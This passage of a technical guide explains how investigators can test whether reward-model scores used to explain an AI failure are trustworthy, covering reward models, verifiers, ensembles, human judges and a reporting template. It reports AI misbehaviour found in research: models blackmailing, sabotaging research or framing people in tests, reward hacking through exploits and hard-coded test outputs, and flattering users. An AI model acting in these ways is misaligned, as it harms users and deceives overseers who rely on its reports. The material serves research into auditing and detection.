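| Llama 3.1 Instruct (three models) | Tulu, alone or with Skywork | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

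The Llama-based reward models were the most accurate on the benchmark and the best at choosing among 16 fixed responses from the starting policy. But they were the worst to train with, and one improved the policy by only 0.4 points. One used the same preference data as several of the matched models, but its policy reached 56.4, while theirs reached at least 59.5. The underlying network is therefore the most likely cause of the gap.

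These reward models could evidently judge the starting policy's responses, so the problem must have begun as the policy changed. Over-optimization would explain that, but the scores may instead have been harder to learn from, for example because they varied too little between responses, which the survey identifies as a separate reason for poor training. *RewardBench 2* doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. In either case, an investigator who has lost the original reward model should not replace it with the top-ranked model from a public ranking.

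Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favor text from their own family of language models. They had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, and those built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen each ranked their own family's text higher than the others did. Fein and colleagues found a related sensitivity to writing style, which correlated with the score at only about 0.1 on average but at 0.2 to 0.4 for some individual language models. Such a preference mostly cancels when every response in a comparison comes from the same policy, but not when an investigator compares the policy's own good responses with a failure written by another model.

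Many reward models that score individual reasoning steps estimate the chance that a partial solution will end in a correct answer, which depends on which policy completes it. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that these estimates were consistently too high, particularly for weaker policies.

### Long episodes with tools

A reward model trained on short chats has learned to judge a response from the response itself. An agent's final message may read well but contradict what a tool returned 20 steps earlier. To score the episode correctly, the reward model has to find that earlier result among thousands of words of output and give it more weight than the polished ending, which comparisons between short chats never required.

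*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests how well reward models judge whole episodes of tool use. Each item contains two attempts at the same request with the same tools, and the reward model has to score the better attempt higher. The requests test four abilities: refusing harmful tasks, recognizing when the tools can't help, planning, and recovering from errors. Episodes run from 2 to 64 turns and average 10.6.

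About 70% of the episodes are unedited attempts by various models. In the rest, the researchers or a language model introduced a fault. Some edits changed the agent's words but not its tool calls or their results, so a judge can detect the fault only by comparing the two. The researchers also controlled for length and formatting so that a judge couldn't infer the answer from those stand-in features.

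Ordinary reward models, reward models that write out their reasoning, and general-purpose AI judges all had substantial difficulty when tested, and their accuracy dropped sharply on long episodes. Ambiguous cases probably don't account for most of this, because two people who judged a sample of the pairs agreed well. Their chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for refusals, where 1 is perfect. However, long episodes also tend to involve harder tasks, so length may not be the only cause of the drop.

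This is a problem for re-scoring because the most serious failures often come from agents. If the developers trained the reward model on chats, the investigator may have a transcript of hundreds of pages and a reward model that has only learned to score the last page.

### Anthropic's preference-model filter

The blackmail work described earlier is a production case. Kutasov and colleagues first tried to fix the behavior by training on situations similar to the tests. They used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI system has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing system's work. An AI judge then removed transcripts in which the model took the unethical option, and the researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts.

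Every training example showed the model declining a temptation very similar to those in the tests, but misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. These figures are averages over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime.

The researchers also tried choosing transcripts by their score from the preference model Anthropic used in reinforcement learning. This did even worse, though they don't give the figure. They believe that the preference model, like Claude itself, was not well calibrated at the time on what behavior was appropriate in this setting. That would fit the lack of tool use in harmlessness training then.

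The evidence for this belief is indirect because the researchers measured how a model behaved after training on the selected transcripts, not how the preference model scored good and bad conduct. A preference model scores everything about a response, so this one may have selected some transcripts in which the model took the unethical option, or in which it declined but gave poor reasons. The second possibility is realistic because reasons mattered a great deal in these experiments. When the researchers prompted the model to reason about its ethical obligations while writing the training responses, and again kept only the responses in which it declined, misbehavior fell to about 3%.

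A direct test would compare responses that accept the unethical option with matched responses that decline it. Without that test, the case shows that the preference model was a poor guide for choosing training examples in this setting, but not that it would have rewarded blackmail.

### Why surprising failures are the hardest to score

Reward models are most accurate on responses like those that labelers have compared many times. Few of the failures that reach an investigator are of this kind, because training tends to remove bad behavior that labelers saw and marked down. Suppose a policy starts with 100 bad habits, of which labelers have seen 90. Training removes 95% of the familiar habits but only 20% of the others:

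- familiar habits that survive: 90 × 0.05 = 4.5
- unfamiliar habits that survive: 10 × 0.80 = 8

Unfamiliar habits were 10% of the total before training but are 64% of what remains after it. These numbers are invented, but the unfamiliar share will rise whenever training is better at removing habits that labelers have seen than habits they haven't seen. A failure that surprises the model's developers is even more likely to be unfamiliar, since they would probably have expected it if it had appeared in their comparisons.

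Some failures are familiar to the reward model and survive training because labelers liked them. Flattery is common in preference data, and a reward model that scores it highly may have learned exactly what the labels taught. The creature metaphors that OpenAI traced to its Nerdy reward were also a by-product of a style the reward was meant to encourage. Scores for such failures are more trustworthy than a score for blackmail by an agent with access to email.

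An unfamiliar failure's score is still the number this reward model would have given that exact text, but it is hard to conclude anything more from it. In the two-feature example, a score of +2 for the fluent, wrong response doesn't show that labelers would approve of such responses, because the labels fit −2 just as well. It also doesn't show how the next reward model will score the response, even if the developers train that model on the same data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on one preference dataset and found that they gave different scores to identical responses, and that the differences were not just constant offsets.

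A low score is no more reliable than a high one. An investigator could conclude from it that the reward was sound and the policy learned the wrong lesson, when the reward model just happened to output −2 instead of +2. The disagreement over unfaithful summaries in the Tulu 3 measurements shows that such a conclusion can easily depend on how someone wrote the examples.

### How verifiers fail differently

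A verifier has no training data, so no input is unfamiliar in this sense. A program that gives 1 when the final answer is 77 applies the same rule to a textbook solution, a page of nonsense and a reply in a language the programmer doesn't speak. If the replay is sound and the parser reads the output correctly, the verifier scores a strange failure as exactly as an ordinary one.

A verifier may check the wrong thing, as when unit tests pass hard-coded outputs. Such an error is usually easier to diagnose than a reward model's, because the investigator can read the tests, see what they leave out, and predict which other failures would pass. Nobody can read a reward model's weights in this way. However, as Liu and colleagues point out in their survey, verifiers need problems with a known answer or a precise specification, so they can't score most conversations.

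AI judges are learned models, so they can also misjudge unfamiliar behavior, but a written rubric at least specifies what to look for. According to the survey, models that write out their reasoning usually handle unfamiliar material better than those that output only a number. In one experiment, both kinds picked the solution they rated best out of 32, on math problems unlike those in their training. The reasoning model chose a correct answer 44.6% of the time, compared with about 39% for the other. But the judges in the tool-use benchmark also had trouble with long episodes.

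An unfamiliar failure may make only some parts of a combined reward unreliable. For example, if a coding agent's reward was the test result plus a reward model's score for its explanation, the test result remains valid even when the model's score has to be set aside.

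## Checking whether a reward-model score can be trusted

Suppose a customer complains that an assistant flattered a weak business plan. The investigator still has the reward model used to train the assistant, and it scores the flattering answer 1.2 points above an acceptable answer that began with the plan's main risk. Under the preference formula, that gap corresponds to a 77% predicted chance that the flattering answer is preferred.

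A frozen reward model, one whose weights have not changed since it was used to train the policy, shows whether training would have favored the flattering answer over the acceptable one. This applies to the exact texts scored, provided nothing else contributed to the reward. It holds even if a score is absurd, because the policy would have received that same score in training.

Reviewers can judge whether the flattering answer is better by the standards the reward model was meant to learn. If 20 reviewers all reject the answer, the score is wrong as a measure of quality, but the investigator should still keep it because, together with the reviews, it shows that the reward encouraged flattery by mistake.

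Most of the checks below address the quality question. Rewriting the failure also helps answer the training question, because the policy could have worded its flattery in many ways, and other wordings may score differently.

### Five checks in order

| Check | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score similar cases with known right answers | A few hours of writing | Covers only the faults that the investigator thought of |
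| 2. Rewrite the failure without changing its meaning | Under an hour, including reading the rewrites | A steady score can still be wrong |
| 3. Measure the failure's distance from the reward model's training data | Little computing, but requires the model's weights and a sample of its data | Familiar-looking text can still get a wrong score |
| 4. Compare independently trained reward models | More computing, and a search for models that really are independent | Errors that all the models share |
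| 5. Ask people or an independent judge | Days of reviewers' time, or much less for an AI judge | People miss faults buried in long episodes, and AI judges tend to make the same mistakes as one another |

If a reward model does no better than chance on the first check, it has failed, and the investigator can skip to the last check.

### Cases with known right answers

For the flattery complaint, the investigator could write 30 short business plans, half of them sound and half with a flaw that anyone can verify, such as a product that costs more to make than it sells for. The investigator would then pair each plan with one response that praises it and one that warns of a fatal flaw. If the reward model scores the right response higher for 27 of the 30 plans, its accuracy is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 97%. A result of 17 out of 30 would be little better than guessing.

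Using more than two versions of each answer can show where the ranking goes wrong. Fein and colleagues, whose tests of hedging came up earlier, set out the order that a sound reward model should follow:

1. correct and direct
2. correct but hedged
3. wrong but hedged
4. wrong and direct

Suppose the scores, in that order, are 2.0, 0.9, −0.1 and 1.1. The reward model scores the correct answer higher when both answers are direct, so it would have passed a test with only direct answers. But it also scores a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one, which matters if the failure under investigation is a confident error.

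### Rewriting the failure

A change of wording that leaves the meaning alone should barely move the score. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, turned this idea into a statistical test and ran it on 26 reward models. They took pairs of responses in which one was known to be better, and calculated the probability that the reward model gave to the better one. They then altered the prompts or the responses and calculated it again. The effect size is

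average drop in probability / standard deviation of the drops

To test whether chance could explain the average drop, they randomly flipped the signs of the individual drops many times and counted how often the resulting average was at least as large as the real one. For example, five pairs with drops of 0.10, 0.02, 0.07, −0.03 and 0.09 have an average drop of 0.05 and an effect size of about 0.92, which is large. But there are only 32 ways to assign the signs, and three of them give an average of 0.05 or more. The p-value is therefore 3/32, or about 9%, so these five pairs are too few to rule out chance.

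The table counts the reward models that became significantly less confident on everyday chat:

| Change | Reward models affected, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Prompt: quotation marks and other emphasis | 2 |
| Prompt: extra spaces around punctuation | 3 |
| Prompt: typing errors | 11 |
| Prompt: a meaningless username at the end | 12 |
| Prompt: a meaningless web link at the end | 13 |
| Response: longer and more detailed | 4 |
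| Response: Markdown formatting | 9 |
| Response: translation with Markdown formatting | 11 |
| Response: synonyms | 20 |
| Response: translation | 22 |

Only four of the models had no significant drop under any of the changes. Some of the drops from synonyms may be justified, since a clumsy synonym can make a good response worse. But a meaningless web link in the prompt doesn't make the response worse, and adding one still affected half of the models. Scores were much steadier on math and code than on chat and safety, where most disputed failures arise.

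Zang and colleagues also trained policies with five of the least fragile reward models and five of the most fragile. They trained each policy once on clean data and once with alterations of this kind, then had GPT-5 compare the two versions. The more fragile the reward model, the worse the version trained with alterations did, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Choosing reward models from the two extremes probably strengthened the correlation, but a reward model's fragility does seem to carry over to the policies trained with it.

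The test counts only drops in confidence, so it treats Markdown formatting as harmless for one Skywork reward model even though the formatting made that model more confident (effect size −0.49). An investigator should count rises too, because a score that formatting can raise is no more trustworthy than one it can lower.

About 20 rewrites are enough for a first look at a single failure. If the flattering answer's lead in score stays between +0.7 and +1.5 across them, the wording hardly matters. If the lead turns negative in 8 of the 20, training would have favored some versions of the flattery and discouraged others, and the report should give that split instead of the original lead of +1.2.

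### Distance from the training data

Before it produces a score, a reward model turns the text into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. Texts that the model treats alike tend to have similar lists, so an investigator can measure how far a failure lies from the training examples. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, used the cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (h · μ) / (|h| × |μ|)

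Here h is the response's representation in the next-to-last layer, averaged over its tokens, and μ is the average representation of a sample of training examples. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, and |h| is the length of the vector h. For example, if μ = (3, 4) and h = (4, 3), the distance is 1 − 24/(5 × 5) = 0.04. If h is (4, −3) instead, the top of the fraction is 0 and the distance is 1.

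A distance of 0.04 can only be interpreted by comparing it with other distances. The investigator should calculate the same distance for responses from the preference data that were not used to compute μ, and report where the failure falls among them. A failure with a larger distance than 99% of those responses is unusual for this reward model.

Cosine distance ignores how much the training examples vary in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

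d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where Σ, the covariance matrix, describes how the training values vary and move together. If they vary independently, the formula divides each difference by that number's standard deviation, squares the result and adds everything up. Suppose that a response differs from the average by 0.5 on two numbers, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with 0.1. Then d² is 0.25 + 25 = 25.25, nearly all of it from the second number.

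*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) turns this distance into an outlier test. If the representations follow a bell curve in every direction, d² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a p-value. For the example above, it is about three in a million. The paper flags responses with a p-value below, for instance, 0.01, and reports that responses that gamed the reward were outliers across four language models and 15 datasets. However, it used a reward model trained to discard information irrelevant to preferences, and it measured distance from the starting policy's responses instead of the preference data. The test may work less well on an ordinary reward model.

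### A detector trained on the reward model's representations

A distance measure flags any unusual response, including unusually good ones. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained specifically to recognize undeserved high scores. A language model called the Hacker learns to get high scores from a frozen reward model. A small network called the Auditor reads the reward model's internal representation of each response and estimates the probability that the response is genuinely good. The Hacker also earns reward for fooling the Auditor, so each has to keep improving.

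Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are simply good, so the researchers needed a way to choose examples of exploits. For each prompt they had a preferred and a rejected response, and they ranked the Hacker's responses by

(1 − C) × G

G is the amount by which the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C measures whether the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response does. If the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 3 and the Hacker's 5, then G is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1. With this G, a response that improves in nearly the same direction (C = 0.9) gets 0.1 and is probably just good, while one with C = 0.2 gets 0.8 and is likely an exploit.

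The researchers then compared 500 genuine responses with 500 exploits, all with reward-model scores above 0.85:

| Average score | Genuine | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The near-tie in the top row follows from how the researchers chose the responses. The Auditor's result shows that the reward model's representations contain information about exploits that its final score leaves out.

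The Auditor is much weaker on exploits unlike those it trained on. When it trained on flattery and was tested on excessive length, or the reverse, it ranked a random genuine response above a random exploit about 75% to 77% of the time. When either the training or the test involved gaming code, this fell to between 55% and 62%, where 50% is chance. Beigi and colleagues also warn that the method can miss faults in the preference data itself. Training the Hacker requires a full round of reinforcement learning, so the method makes sense for checking many failures under one reward model, but not for a single complaint.

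The Auditor can also become part of the training reward. In the method's second stage, training multiplies the reward by a power of the Auditor's estimate, which is the square for flattery. With the average values in the table, an exploit would earn 0.89 × 0.21² = 0.04 and a genuine response 0.91 × 0.89² = 0.72. If the investigator added the Auditor only after training, the exploit's training reward is still 0.89.

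### Comparing five reward models

To check the flattery score, the investigator has four other reward models score the same two answers. On a common scale, the flattering answer's score minus the other answer's is +1.2 for the original model and +0.9, −0.4, +1.5 and −0.8 for the other four. The investigator uses these margins because, as *Helping or Herding?* points out, raw scores contain arbitrary constants that would make their median or minimum meaningless.

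- mean: 2.4 / 5 = +0.48
- standard deviation: 1.02
- standard error: 1.02 / √5 = 0.46

With only five values, the 95% range extends 2.78 standard errors either way, from −0.78 to +1.74. This corresponds to a predicted preference between 31% and 85%, which is too wide to support a conclusion about quality. This uncertainty doesn't change the answer to the training question, because the other four models weren't used in training. If the original model were lost, the investigator would have only the substitutes and couldn't answer the training question either.

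Even this wide range is too narrow, because it assumes that the five models make independent errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the number of independent models that J correlated ones are worth:

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Correlation also makes the models look more precise than they are, because the spread of their scores reflects only the errors they don't share. To correct for both effects, the investigator divides the variance of the margins, here 1.04, by (1 − ρ), then by the effective number of models, and takes the square root:

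| Correlation between errors | Effective number of models | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.46 |
| 0.39 | 1.95 | 0.93 |
| 0.56 | 1.54 | 1.24 |

The 0.39 is the average correlation among nine AI judges on language tasks, as measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The 0.56 follows from Afrin and Shihab's estimate that a panel of four reward models was worth about 1.5 independent ones. This correlation may be too high, because they used another learned model as a stand-in for true quality, and that model's errors look like errors shared by the whole panel. With either value, the standard error is well above the mean of 0.48.

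### Why agreement wouldn't settle it

Suppose all five reward models had instead given the flattering answer a lead of +1.2. The standard error would be zero, and the result would look conclusive. But the scores would be the same in both of these cases:

- the flattering answer is better by 1.2, and no model makes an error
- the flattering answer is worse by 0.8, and every model overrates it by 2.0

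Afrin and Shihab prove in general that no calculation on the scores alone can reveal an error that all the reward models share. Adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting it from every reward model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Detecting a shared error therefore requires outside evidence, such as a verifier.

Shared errors are common in practice. For *Helping or Herding?*, researchers at Google pretrained five networks at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed within each size. The seed set the starting weights and the sample of text each network saw. The researchers turned the networks into reward models, trained policies against the group, and found five bad habits that the whole group rewarded. For example, assistants began to write lists, which appeared in about half of their answers by the end of training. Only about 8% of answers in the preference data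 were lists, and lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the labels did not favor them. Policies trained to summarize well doubled the length of their summaries, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

According to the researchers, scores from a group of reward models differ usefully on borderline cases but can wrongly agree on text far from the training data, because all the models generalize in the same way. The researchers' models had the same architecture and were trained on the same text and preference data.

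Using different base networks removes some shared errors, such as the inherited preferences that *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* describes. Five models built on Llama might all favor words such as "Freedom", and their agreement would reflect their common origin.

Memory requirements push developers toward reward models with a common origin. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, ten separate reward models took up about 90 GB, while ten that shared one frozen network and differed only in the final scoring layer took up about 9 GB. The investigator should look for models that differ in both base network and preference data, and list each model's network and data in the report.

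### When distance and disagreement conflict

Distance from the training data and disagreement among reward models are both standard warning signs that a score may be unreliable, but in *Pessimism's Paradox* they moved in opposite directions. Sahoo and colleagues trained versions of a Qwen model by direct preference optimization, using three strengths of a setting meant to keep a policy close to its starting point. They then trained each version further on math problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward. From the weakest setting to the strongest, the distance from the reward models' training data fell from about 0.175 to 0.163, while the standard deviation among the three reward models' scores rose from 1.80 to 2.09.

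An investigator who checked only distance would have trusted the scores most at the strongest setting, where the reward models disagreed most. The evidence for a general pattern is weak, because the change in distance is small and, with only three settings, unrelated numbers would rise or fall steadily a third of the time. The procedure also measures distance before the further training and disagreement during it, so the two numbers may describe different responses. The paper's conclusion describes the responses as leaving the training distribution, but its own measurements contradict this.

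Still, nothing guarantees that the two signs will agree, so it helps to know what each combination suggests:

| | Reward models agree | Reward models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the training data | The score is probably typical of models trained this way, though they may share an error | The data contains similar text but doesn't determine how to score it |
| Far from the training data | The models may be extending the same mistake | The score is close to arbitrary |

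Only the top-left combination supports the score, and even then the score needs outside evidence. A warning on either measure is a reason to doubt the score, even if the other measure is reassuring.

### People and independent judges

The best outside evidence is a fact that a program can check. If the business plan's costs exceed its revenue, arithmetic shows that praising its finances is wrong, whatever score the reward models give the praise. When there is nothing to calculate, the investigator should ask people to compare the two answers, shown in random order and without their scores.

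An AI judge is cheaper than a human one, but its errors may not be independent of the reward model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Choosing a strong judge from another developer therefore only partly avoids shared errors.

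A panel of judges doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families but provided only about as much information as two independent votes, and the panel was no better than its best member. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions, and the majority of 100 human annotators agreed with them on 90.9% of those. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. People also find many of the questions ambiguous, so unanimous verdicts may be more reliable on clearer cases.

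Independent judges can also contradict one another. Afrin and Shihab held back two learned models from different families to act as outside judges. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Investigators most need a judge for open-ended prompts, because no verifier exists, so human reviewers are worth paying for there if the failure is serious.

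### A reporting template

The report should answer the training question and the quality question separately, and either answer can be "no verdict". The training question has no verdict if the original reward model is lost, part of the reward is missing, or the rewrites give mixed results. The quality question has no verdict if outside evidence is missing or conflicting. In either case, the report should also state what would settle the question, so that the next investigator can continue from there.

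Here is the template filled in for the flattery complaint:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Failure | Praises a weak business plan and mentions its main risk only in the last sentence |
| Scorer | The frozen reward model that trained this policy; no other reward terms |
| Kind of score | First-time |
| Comparison | +1.2 over an acceptable answer; second highest of nine responses to the prompt |
| Known cases | 27 of 30 ranked correctly |
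| Rewrites | 20 rewrites, with leads from +0.7 to +1.5 |
| Distance | Farther out than 62% of comparable responses in the preference data |
| Other reward models | +0.9, −0.4, +1.5, −0.8; two share a base network with the original |
| Outside evidence | 11 of 20 reviewers preferred the flattering answer |
| Would training have favored the failure? (yes / no / no verdict) | Yes, in all the wordings tested |
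| Is the score a correct judgment of quality? (yes / no / no verdict) | No verdict: the reviewers and the other reward models are divided |
| What would settle it | About 100 more reviewers, with instructions on how to weigh encouragement against warning of risks |
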